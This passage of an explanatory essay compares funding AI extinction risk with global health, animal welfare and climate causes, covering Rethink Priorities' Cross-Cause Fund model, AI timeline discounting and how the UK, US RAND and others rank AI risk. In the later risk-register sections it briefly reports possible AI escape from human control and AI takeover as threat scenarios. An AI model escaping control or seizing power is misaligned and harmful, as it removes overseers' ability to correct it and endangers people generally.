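It also treats extinction as if it happened today. Someone with 40 years left who dies in 30 years loses only ten, so the table overstates the loss to people now alive. Counting everyone alive at the time of extinction would instead raise the estimated loss. The Commission expects the population to peak at 9.5 billion in 2064, and if those people also had 40 years left, extinction that year would cost 380 billion life-years. The table doesn't count later generations.

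The 33 billion life-years for AI is an expected loss, while the 23.1 billion for obesity is the difference between two futures, so comparing them can't show that AI is the higher priority. If the best policies could cut a 3% risk of extinction only to 2.5%, the expected loss would be 9.8 billion life-years, but those policies could prevent only 1.6 billion of that. The difference can also be larger than the expected loss. If the risk were 1% in a plausible best future and 10% in a plausible worst one, the difference would be about 30 billion, even if the most likely risk were 3%.

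The Commission's 10.4 billion is close to the 9.8 billion in the second row, but this may be a coincidence. The Commission's figure is about eight times the total expected loss at 0.4%, and still more than four times that loss if each death is counted as 70 lost years instead of 40. The Commission therefore probably gave weight to higher probabilities, to AI disasters short of extinction, or to both. Cribb reports that the Commission called its own conclusion about the risk of catastrophe "tenuous".

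### From burden to cost

The Commission's ranking covers scale and, because it counts only avoidable harm, part of tractability, but it leaves out the cost of avoiding that harm. At the bednets' price of $67 per year of healthy life, avoiding the entire burden of obesity would justify spending up to about $1.5 trillion between now and 2100. That is roughly $20 billion a year, or $20 a year for each of the billion or so people who have obesity. A tax on sugary drinks could easily cost less than that, since it raises money, whereas weight-loss drugs for everyone would cost far more.

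For climate change, the equivalent limit is about $130 billion in total, and the world already invests $1.9 trillion every year. But most of that money buys energy people would have paid for anyway, and the health figure leaves out most of the damage from warming. Even so, climate spending is very unlikely to match bednets on health grounds alone. The limit for malicious AI is about $690 billion, more than 370 times what donors expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. That is not a strong argument for spending more, because nobody knows how much of the 10.4 billion the money would avoid.

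Besides cost, the totals leave out who bears the burden. Sub-Saharan Africa would bear around 70% of the avoidable burden from a collapse in health aid, according to Europa Press. A donor who gives priority to the worst off might therefore fund health aid ahead of obesity, even if both cost the same per DALY.

### Rethink Priorities' first model

Rethink Priorities tried to include costs, animals and future generations in its *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* (2023). Users could enter a range for each uncertain input, such as how much a project would reduce the risk of extinction. The software then picked a value from every range, calculated the good done per $1,000, and repeated this thousands of times.

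The main finding was that estimates for global health projects stayed within a fairly narrow range, while those for existential risk depended heavily on how long humanity would last and how many people would be alive. A few runs with very long or populous futures could account for most of the average existential risk estimate. Duffy's study of donors' attitudes to such long shots was part of the same research programme.

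The 2023 model helped people see which assumptions mattered, but it didn't tell a donor how to divide a budget. Its successor does.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund divides money

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities announced its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them on to eight other funds (*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, 2026). Two work on global health, including one that reduces lead poisoning, and three work on animal welfare. The other three cover AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The fund did not include climate change at launch, but Rethink Priorities planned to add it.

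The researchers first estimate what an extra dollar achieves in each fund now. They score health funds in years of life saved, years of illness averted and doublings of someone's income for a year. They score animal funds in years of suffering avoided, separately for chickens, fish, shrimp and other invertebrates. They score the three catastrophic-risk funds in expected years of life saved. They also estimate how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as each fund receives more money.

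Each fund's results then go into a grid with six rows for time and eight columns for risk. The time periods are 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–100, 100–500 and over 500 years from now. The risk columns range from plain expected value to versions that discount optimistic scenarios or give extra weight to avoiding harm. A grant can therefore have 48 values, depending on when its effects happen and how the donor feels about risk.

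None of this yet says how much a hen matters compared with a person. That comes from the worldviews, each of which combines a set of moral weights with a weight for every time period, an attitude to risk and an adjustment for the chance of an AI catastrophe. One year of human life has a weight of 1, and the researchers express everything else relative to it. A fund's score under a worldview is:

score = (weight on period 1 × value in period 1) + … + (weight on period 6 × value in period 6)

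The values come from the risk column that fits the worldview, adjusted by that worldview's moral weights. The grid leaves out moral weights, so anyone who disagrees with the weight given to hens can change that one number without redoing the estimates for every fund.

The next step allocates an assumed budget of $200 million, $2 million at a time, and lowers a fund's score each time it receives money. Suppose one fund starts with a score of 10 and loses a tenth of its score with each $2 million, while another has a constant score of 8. The first fund gets the first $6 million, as its score falls from 10 to 9 to 8.1. The third $2 million lowers its score to 7.3, so the next $2 million goes to the second fund.

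The best split therefore depends on the assumed budget. If donors in this example gave only $4 million, all of it should go to the first fund, but a split calculated for $200 million would send most of that $4 million to the second. Rethink Priorities applies one recommended split to every donation. That suits a small pool only if donors elsewhere are also moving money in similar proportions, or if the worldviews support dividing even a small budget.

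In the May 2026 split, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, one of the three animal funds, received 13%. On $200 million, that would be $26 million, a large sum in a field where donors spend only a few hundred million dollars a year. Rethink Priorities expects the percentages to change as it adds funds and revises its estimates.

### Why the last time period matters so much

The sixth period has no end, so it has an enormous influence on the score for preventing extinction. Suppose 10 billion people are alive at any time and humanity would last a million years if it avoided extinction today. The first five periods together cover 500 years and contain 5 trillion life-years, while the sixth contains about 10,000 trillion.

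The next table shows how the total changes with the weight on the sixth period when the first five have full weight. The last column gives the score of $1,000 spent on AI work, using the superforecasters' 0.4% risk estimate and the same assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. Spending $1,000 on bednets scores 15.

| Weight on effects after 500 years | Weighted life-years at stake | Share from after 500 years | Score of $1,000 of AI work |
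|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 trillion | 0% | 200 |
| 0.01% | 6 trillion | 17% | 240 |
| 0.05% | 10 trillion | 50% | 400 |
| 1% | 105 trillion | 95% | 4,200 |
| 100% | 10,005 trillion | 99.95% | 400,000 |

Even a 1% weight on the distant future makes that future 95% of the score. AI work already beats bednets in the first row because the next 500 years include many people who aren't born yet. If a worldview also gave those people no weight, only the life-years of people alive now would count, and AI work and bednets are close on that measure.

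Thorstad's objection to the longtermist argument applies here too. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction in every later century, it would last about 100 more centuries on average, and the sixth period would contain roughly 100 trillion life-years. With a weight of 1%, that period would then supply about a sixth of the score instead of nearly all of it. The sixth period dominates only if its weight is more than tiny or if humanity is likely to last for a very long time. If humanity is likely to last that long, a donor who picks a low weight as a compromise between caring about the far future and ignoring it may find that the far future still determines nearly all of the score.

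### Combining worldviews that disagree

Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a credence, meaning how likely it is to be right, and combines the worldviews using up to nine methods. It then gives each method a credence and averages the allocations the methods produce. The organisation thinks putting everything into one cause would require far more confidence in a single set of moral judgements than anyone should have.

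The choice of method for combining worldviews can matter more than the choice of worldviews. Suppose a donor gives 45% credence to a worldview in which only people alive today matter, 45% to one that gives most weight to animals, and 10% to one that gives the far future full weight. Each worldview ranks a different fund first, and each extra dollar to a fund does as much good as the last. If the donor maximises expected choice-worthiness, which weights each worldview's scores by its credence, they give all the money to the AI fund.

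Nash bargaining, one of the methods in the model, gives a very different answer. It chooses the split that makes this product as large as possible, where each gain is measured against what that worldview would get without a deal:

(gain to worldview A)^0.45 × (gain to worldview B)^0.45 × (gain to worldview C)^0.10

If a worldview gets nothing without a deal, the best split is 45%, 45% and 10%. Multiplying the far-future worldview's scores by a trillion doesn't change the best split, because it multiplies the product by the same factor for every possible split.

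AI therefore gets 100% of the money under one method and 10% under the other. A donor who gives the first method 20% credence and the second 80% would give AI 28% of the money (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10%). No experiment can show whether 20% is the right credence. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, says some of these inputs, including the choice of methods, are his own.

### Can the inputs bear this much weight?

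The fund's estimates for existential risk are much weaker than its estimates for health, which can draw on trials. When Rethink Priorities can't get data on a fund, it relies on existing research and expert opinion. In Duffy's scenarios, the effect of $1 billion on existential risk ranged from 0.5 to 1,000 basis points, a factor of 2,000. Both kinds of estimate look alike in the same grid. The cautious risk columns help by marking down projects whose value depends on optimistic scenarios, but someone still has to guess how likely those scenarios are.

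The model also leaves out most of the effects that one cause has on another. For example, it counts no benefit to animals from a biosecurity fund, and it subtracts nothing from a health fund's benefit if the people the fund saves eat meat. The effect of eating meat might be large. There are about 3.4 farmed chickens alive for each person in the world, so if a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years and eats an average amount of chicken and eggs, that adds about 200 years of chicken life. With Rethink Priorities' median weight of 33%, and the earlier assumption that a year on a farm is a tenth as bad as a healthy human year is good, the harm equals 6.7 human years, or about 11% of the benefit of saving the child. The true figure is probably lower, because people in the countries that receive nets eat much less chicken than average. Rethink Priorities says it may add such effects later.

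The worldview credences are harder to defend, since there is nothing to check them against. Nick Laing, who criticised the make-up of the research team, thinks a project like this may involve hundreds of subjective decisions. He compares it to economics, where Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman both did excellent work but often reached almost opposite conclusions. Davis replies that judging a team by its background is crude. If many of GiveWell's staff had worked on malaria, he argues, that might be because malaria is an important part of GiveWell's job. He also points out that the effects of changing some inputs are hard to predict, which makes it harder to bias the result on purpose, though this doesn't prevent unintentional bias.

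The organisations behind at least five of the eight funds have also given grants to Rethink Priorities, which disclosed this in its announcement. It says it made its own estimates and that nobody outside the organisation helped choose the funds.

Its main defence of the model is that deciding without one is worse. A donor who divides money between bed nets and AI safety without a model still has to compare a child's life with a small reduction in extinction risk, but does so by intuition, and other people can't see how. With a model, the donor can double the weight on animals and see how much the split changes. Rethink Priorities' Donor Compass quiz lets anyone do this. The organisation estimates that only 2% of the effort effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went into comparing causes.

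This is a convincing reason to build such models, but a weaker reason to follow their recommendations. Someone who learns from the quiz that their answer depends almost entirely on how much weight they give the far future has learnt something useful, even if every estimate in the grid is wrong. A donor who gives to the fund without looking at the assumptions is adopting Rethink Priorities' judgement instead of their own, though that may still be an improvement, since its researchers have thought about the question for much longer than most donors. Davis says he wishes other groups would build similar models. If separate teams of global health specialists and AI safety researchers did so and reached similar splits, donors would have much more reason to trust the percentages.

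## Whether AI progress changes the value of other causes

A donor using a model like Rethink Priorities' also has to allow for the chance that AI will transform the world before a grant has finished doing good. Some people who work on poverty or animals now doubt the value of their own projects for this reason. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, separates three claims behind the doubt:

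1. A catastrophe could cut the benefits short. A child saved from malaria in 2027 gains only three years if AI kills everyone in 2030.
2. AI could solve the problem anyway, for example by finding a cure for malaria.
3. AI could change which interventions work, so donors should wait and see.

These three claims are separate from the claim that AI work does more good per dollar. Some readers objected that the per-dollar claim is the main argument for AI work, and that if it is true, it hardly matters whether AI also makes other work less useful. They are right about donors who already think AI work does far more good per dollar. But the three claims can change which cause people choose if they think the causes are close, or if they are deciding between malaria prevention and hen welfare.

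### How soon it might happen

The shortest timelines among prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Experts on the LEAP panel expect a much slower transition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts for affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%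 by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, or roughly 2% a year.

The two groups disagree even more than the dates suggest, because the panel's milestone is easier to reach. But the panel answered in April and May 2026, while the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past.

### Discounting for upheaval

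Suppose each year carries a 10% chance that the world changes so much that a planned benefit no longer counts. A benefit 20 years away then keeps 12% of its value:

0.9^20 = 12%

At 3% a year, it keeps 54%. The next table applies both rates to four projects with invented but plausible timings.

| Project | When the benefits come | Value kept at 10% a year | Value kept at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
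| Malaria net, counting deaths prevented | Over the next 2 years | 95% | 98.5% |
| Malaria net, counting the child's years of life | Over the next 60 years | 17% | 47% |
| School programme that raises earnings | For 40 years, starting in 10 | 9% | 43% |
| Cage-free law | For 10 years, starting in 3 | 47% | 80% |
| Clean-energy research grant | For 30 years, starting in 15 | 7% | 42% |

One reader of the Rethink Priorities post argued that AI should hardly affect donations to bed nets, since a net lasts only about three years. This is true if the donor counts deaths prevented, but not if the donor counts years of life, because most of the years a saved child gains come decades later. Discounted at 10% a year, 60 years of life count as only about ten. The cage-free law keeps nearly three times as large a share of its value, so a donor who counts years of life and expects upheaval soon has a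 reason to move money from nets to hen welfare.

GiveWell already discounts for this kind of uncertainty. According to *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 post, its 4% annual discount rate then included 1.4 percentage points for events that might radically change the world. By the post's calculations, raising the rate to 5% would have cut the estimated value of deworming by 19%, and raising it to 7% would have cut it by about 45%. Deworming is especially sensitive to the discount rate because much of its estimated benefit is higher income in adulthood.

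A constant yearly discount rate doesn't fit the beliefs of someone who expects AI to transform the world very soon. Suppose a donor is certain that the transition will come within two years, thinks there is a 30% chance that it will wipe out the benefits of today's projects, and expects little danger after that. Benefits 20 years away then keep about 70% of their value, compared with roughly 55% at a constant 3% a year. Very short timelines can therefore justify a smaller discount on distant benefits than moderate timelines do, if little danger remains after the transition.

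### Whether AI would solve the problem anyway

The calculation also treats extinction and a cure for malaria as the same kind of event, since either could make a planned benefit stop counting. But extinction would cut short the life of a child saved by a net, while a cure would not. A cure in 2035 would come too late for a child who would have died in 2027 without the net, and the saved child would live to enjoy whatever else AI brings. In Bostrom's model of a good outcome, life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If a saved child had even a 5% chance of that, it would add about 70 years to the expected benefit, more than doubling it. Faster AI progress could therefore also raise the value of saving lives now, though few donors would want to rely on such a speculative number.

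The other three projects are more likely to lose value as AI advances. If AI takes over most mental work, a better education might no longer raise anyone's earnings. A cage-free law would do little if cheap cultivated meat left few animals on farms, though that may never happen. The clean-energy grant is the most at risk, because AI might make the same discovery before the human researchers do.

However, discovery is often only one of the steps. Suppose a new malaria treatment needs a successful drug, money to buy it and a way to deliver it, with chances of 50%, 60% and 60%. The overall chance is 18%. If AI raises the chance of a successful drug to 95% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises only to 34%. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, for example, but US aid cuts removed much of the money and staff that got them to patients. Rethink Priorities' team cites an estimate that such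 political failures could cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030, though the estimate was made before the US recommitted $50 billion to aid.

The team also suggests asking whether anyone will use AI to make the problem worse. Nobody profits from making malaria resistant to drugs, but meat companies can use AI to cut costs and to defend their business against campaigners who also use it. AI by itself is therefore more likely to solve malaria than to solve factory farming.

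### How the Cross-Cause Fund adjusts for AI

When the Cross-Cause Fund launched in May 2026, Rethink Priorities discounted the score of every fund outside AI safety by the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe under each worldview. For example, a 40% probability reduced the score by 40%.

The default was 40%, which would be a very high estimate for catastrophe alone. Marcus Davis explained that it also covered the chance that AI would make today's projects pointless. He chose it after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and hoped to replace it with something better.

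The size of the discount mattered little. Davis reported that raising it to 90% moved little extra money to AI safety and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Duffy's results help explain why AI safety gained so little. For a donor averse to making no difference, most existential-risk projects score below zero, so cage-free campaigns still beat them after a 90% discount.

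Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* still described the discount as part of the model in August, when the fund had just distributed its first $700,000. The current method, in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, gives each fund its own multiplier for the effects of AI and handles extinction separately. The multiplier is below 1 if AI makes the fund's work less cost-effective and above 1 if AI makes it more so.

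Suppose a health fund scores 10 and a biosecurity fund scores 8. Discounting both by 40% lowers them to 6 and 4.8, so health stays ahead. If the multipliers are instead 0.7 for health and 1.3 for biosecurity, because AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, the scores become 7 and 10.4, and biosecurity moves ahead. Separate multipliers are clearly better than a uniform discount, since AI doesn't affect every cause in the same way. But someone still has to choose them, and there is even less evidence for their values than for the probability of a catastrophe.

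### Reasons to keep funding other causes

Timelines could be wrong, and they have moved a lot within the past year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. People have also been confidently wrong about other technologies. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under a single world government.

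Suffering in the next few years also matters, whatever happens later. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives this as one reason the fund doesn't put everything into AI safety. This is a good argument for projects that work quickly, such as cage-free campaigns, but a weak one for a clean-energy grant that takes 15 years to have an effect.

Some work becomes more valuable because a transition to advanced AI is coming. For example, if more people can learn from AI how to make a biological weapon, restricting the ingredients matters more. Banning an especially cruel farming technology could also be much easier before companies have invested in it. And if people's attitudes today shape the values that developers give to AI, persuading people to care about animals could affect far more animals than are alive now.

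The same uncertainty affects AI safety. If the chance of a transition is 10% each year, a safety research programme that needs 15 years has only a 21% chance of finishing before it happens. Later AI systems might also do today's safety research better, as they might today's malaria research. A donor who rejects slow health projects for these reasons should also reject slow AI safety projects.

Large funders can prepare for both fast and slow progress. Suppose one set of projects helps only if AI transforms the world soon, another helps only if it doesn't, both matter equally, and the good each does grows with the logarithm of its funding. A funder who thinks there is a 70% chance of fast progress should put 70% of the money into the first set and 30% into the second. Someone giving $10,000 should give it all to whichever set has less than its share of total funding.

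Waiting to donate until the effects of AI are clearer is riskier than it sounds. Rethink Priorities thinks donors who don't mind risk should consider saving a fair share of their money, since investments may grow quickly and AI may create better things to fund. But if there is a 10% chance each year that the money becomes useless, it has to grow by more than 11% a year to break even, and faster still if the best opportunities are available now. Markets can also crash, governments can seize the gains, and donors can lose interest. Rethink Priorities advises people worried about AI safety to give more now. Causes also lose experienced staff when their funding stops, and a malaria programme would take longer to rebuild than to pause.

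One critic thought Rethink Priorities' team had picked too easy a target in the claim that other work is useless. The critic suggested that AI might instead cut the value of that work by 50–90%, which could still justify moving a lot of money. The team agreed that AI can greatly reduce a project's value, but didn't want to replace one general rule with another, since AI raises the value of some projects. The discounting table supports both sides, since a 10% yearly risk cuts the value in three of the five rows by more than 80% but cuts the value of preventing deaths with nets by only 5%.

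### What AI had changed by 2026

Some people argue that AI is no longer one cause among several, because it will determine what works in all of them. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argues that AI will probably reshape the world within 10 to 15 years, and that people working on every cause should ask whether their projects would survive the change. The evidence so far shows that AI is changing the tools used in several fields but has not made the older ones obsolete.

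In drug development, the best-known case is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. The result is promising, but fewer than 20 patients took the highest dose. The rest of the process is also still slow. Insilico began testing the drug in people around 2021, and the drug still has to succeed in a larger trial before regulators can approve it. A malaria drug that AI designed tomorrow would probably arrive after the bed nets handed out today had worn out.

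AI is already helping some clinics in poor countries. Penda Health, a Nairobi clinic operator, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits in 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, so the study does not yet show that the tool improves health. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, about 0.1% of one year's health aid. Better diagnoses can only help patients if clinics also have the medicine to treat them, so AI may make some conventional aid more valuable.

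India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 2025. A farmer who sows too early can lose the seed, and one who waits too long loses part of the growing season. Forecasts like these could help poor farmers cope with a changing climate at very little cost per person, though they do not reduce emissions. They might therefore be a better use of money than some older programmes.

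AI is also changing how donors do research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes asking AI to look for mistakes in GiveWell's own work. GiveWell found this worthwhile in some cases and plans to keep testing newer models.

These examples support asking every charity how AI will affect its plans. But the work in each example still depends on trials, clinics or farmers that AI doesn't provide, so the examples don't justify treating AI as the only thing that matters.

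### Preparing a cause for AI or moving its money

A health funder who takes AI seriously could pay for trial sites that can test new drugs quickly, or help clinics introduce the tools that work. An animal charity could campaign for welfare rules on automated farms. Both would still be working on their own causes. Deciding to move the money to AI safety would require different evidence.

Suppose $1 million spent on nets does 100 units of good. AI progress then cuts that to 60, but helping clinics use AI would do 90. The right choice depends on how much good the same money would do in AI safety:

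| Good done by $1 million of AI safety work | Best choice for the health donor |
|---|---|
| 80 | Switch from nets to clinics |
| 95 | Move to AI safety, because AI has made health work less valuable |
| 120 | Move to AI safety, which was already the better choice |

Even if AI has undermined an old project, a donor therefore has to check whether the cause has a better one before leaving it. After about two days' work on *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) concluded that the field didn't yet need radical changes. They found some promising ideas but thought these needed more research before anyone funded them.

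AI progress is also changing how much money each cause has. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people made rich by AI could want to give an extra $37–100 billion a year, with much of the early money spent on making the AI transition go well. Global health has already benefited. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* infers that the commitment was so large because of expected AI wealth, and reports that Coefficient Giving's belief that AI could transform global health also influenced the decision.

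New money on this scale would lower the value of an extra dollar much more in AI safety than in global health. A tenth of Ransohoff's lower figure is $3.7 billion a year. Adding that to the $1.85 billion that donors expect to spend on AI safety in 2026 would triple the total, and with logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do a third as much good. Adding the same amount to the $39 billion of health aid would lower the value of an extra dollar there by only about 9%. Someone who moves from malaria to AI safety because AI safety is neglected should therefore check whether it still is once that money arrives.

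## How governments rank AI among national and global risks

Governments have to prepare for any threat to their people, so many keep a risk register, a list of possible emergencies scored by likelihood and impact. The UK has published one since 2008, and the July 2026 edition has 95 entries. Pandemics are among the highest-scoring. AI isn't scored on the same scale, mainly because of how officials define an emergency.

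### How the UK scores an emergency

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance of it happening within five years, or within two years for deliberate threats, which change faster. They score its impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe effects across seven areas, such as human welfare, the economy and international order.

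In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen. The table compares this scenario with some other entries in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% | 5 (catastrophic) |
| Loss of drinking water | 5–25% | 5 |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | Over 25% | 4 (significant) |
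| Severe space weather | 5–25% | 4 |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | 1–5% | 4 |
| Major flooding | 1–5% | 4 |
| Heatwave | 1–5% | 4 |

A nuclear exchange outside the UK scores the same as a flood because officials measure the effect on the UK and its interests. The heatwave's likelihood is not rated higher, presumably because the scenario is much worse than the summer of 2025, the UK's warmest on record.

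### Why AI is a "chronic" risk

All these entries are acute risks, which occur at a particular time and need an emergency response. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. It covers 26 such risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, and assesses them by a different method.

Climate change is also a chronic risk, but much of its harm still gets a score because floods and heatwaves have their own entries. This works less well for AI, because existing entries cover cyberattacks that AI makes easier but not an AI system that escapes human control.

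AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department covers loss of control in a separate AI risk register.

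The July edition didn't change this. The government added seven risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, a cyberattack on the water supply and a widespread digital failure, but none is about AI itself. Defence Online (2026) reports that the update reflects AI's role in making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

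The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on risks that could seriously set back civilisation or cause extinction, a kind of risk that the UK's method tends to leave out. Officials must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years and list even very unlikely threats. The first report was due in December 2023, and later ones are due every ten years, so their assessments of AI could become outdated between reports.

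The research organisation RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed unclassified research on six hazards and asked the same questions about each. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, social and economic instability, and "reduced human capability", which includes people losing control over their surroundings. An AI takeover could therefore count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

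| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data or rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on the explosions, weaker on indirect effects | Rising |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens | Rising |
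| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, unclear when and where | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | One 3-kilometre object in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescopes | Constant or falling |

Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the six risks by probability. They argued that the evidence for several of them was too thin, and that a single number would not show how differently a volcanic eruption and a war come about. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves officials without the figures they would need to divide a budget among the risks.

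"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term here, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Willis and colleagues warned against confusing low confidence with low probability. They expected AI mainly to amplify other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. They called the chance of an AI takeover over the next century unknowable and found no compelling evidence that one could happen within 30 years.

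That last judgement is now two years old, and AI has advanced quickly since. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may outperform top experts before 2028. A takeover would require more than ability, but one now looks possible within 30 years.

The Act requires officials to follow the assessment with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, test that strategy in an exercise and report back to Congress. It isn't clear from public documents whether they have done so. In the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), President Trump gave officials 240 days to produce a national risk register that would inform federal budgets, while moving more responsibility for preparedness to states and individuals. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which shares responsibility for carrying out the Act, has lost experienced staff and lacks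 strategic direction, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce*, a 2026 audit.

### Other official lists

International bodies have also found AI hard to place. The United Nations' disaster office and the International Science Council had a list of 302 hazards, and the council's *Hazards with escalation potential governing the drivers of global and existential catastrophes* (2023) picked out ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. AI was not among them, but the council separately named AI and climate change as the two processes most able to create or worsen other hazards. This could place AI above or below the ten, depending on how a government uses the list.

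Switzerland's 2020 national risk analysis compared 44 hazards, none of which was AI, and put a long electricity shortage and an influenza pandemic among the largest. In February 2025, China's government mentioned AI security in its revised national emergency plan, which also covers epidemics and natural disasters. The plan doesn't rank these risks, but it gives officials a reason to prepare for an AI emergency.

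The US National Intelligence Council was more direct in *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, which listed runaway AI alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war as possible existential threats. The council was writing about the distant future and didn't have to score the risks.

### What a register's method hides

A short horizon makes rare disasters look negligible. An event with a 0.1% chance each year has a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, 3% within 30 and almost 10% within a century. These probabilities fall into three different likelihood bands on the UK's scale. The shorter horizon for deliberate acts has a similar effect. If the annual chance of an AI disaster were 2%, its likelihood would be 9.6% over the five years used for accidents but only 4% over the two years used for attacks, which is one band lower.

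The impact scale also stops at 5. Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of killing 500,000 people in the UK, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all 69 million. The expected death toll is 50,000 for the first and 69,000 for the second. Both would score 5 for impact, but the first would be three bands higher for likelihood. A register therefore can't show that extinction is worse than a bad pandemic, even if we count only people alive today.

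When a government writes one scenario per risk, it leaves out the extreme cases before scoring begins. The pandemic entry describes a disease that makes many people ill, and preparing for it may do little against a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible. Loss of control over AI is even harder to reduce to one scenario, because experts disagree about what an AI system would do.

Still, officials could score an AI catastrophe on the UK risk register. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The first figure falls in the register's lowest likelihood band, and the second is on the border between the next two. A low likelihood wouldn't exclude an AI catastrophe, and officials don't always require a precedent. The register already includes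 a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack at a likelihood of 1% or less, although nothing on that scale has happened in the UK.

A precedent clearly helps, though. The new digital failure entry draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and the latest power-cut assessment uses lessons from Spain and Portugal in 2025. The digital entry appeared two years after the outage. At the same pace, an AI incident in 2026 would lead to an entry in 2028, which may be too late if the shortest AI timelines are right.

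The classified assessment might already include AI scenarios that the public version omits, since the UK government says it leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the register. But secret assessments aren't necessarily thorough. A 2024 review by the National Academies found few US government analyses of the overall risk of nuclear war, a danger officials have worried about for 80 years. Decision-makers often relied on their own judgement, informed by intelligence.

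### Economic motives or method

Governments want the growth that AI could bring, so they may play down the danger. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that one of the government's five scenarios for 2030 combines substantial growth with widespread job losses and "severe risks". A minister who expects both has a reason to emphasise the growth.

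But that report is also evidence against the suspicion, since the government itself published the severe risks. The government has also discussed the danger in public, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to hide it. In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). By September he was AI minister and was urging countries to "harden and build defenses" after warnings of an extinction-level event (*U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, Ahmed, 2026).

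The methods behind these assessments explain their treatment of AI better than doubts about its seriousness or a wish to protect the AI industry. The UK classes both AI and climate change as chronic risks, and it openly accepts that climate change is serious. The International Science Council has no AI industry to protect, yet it also kept AI off its list of ten. RAND didn't give a probability for AI, but it didn't give an overall probability for pandemics either.

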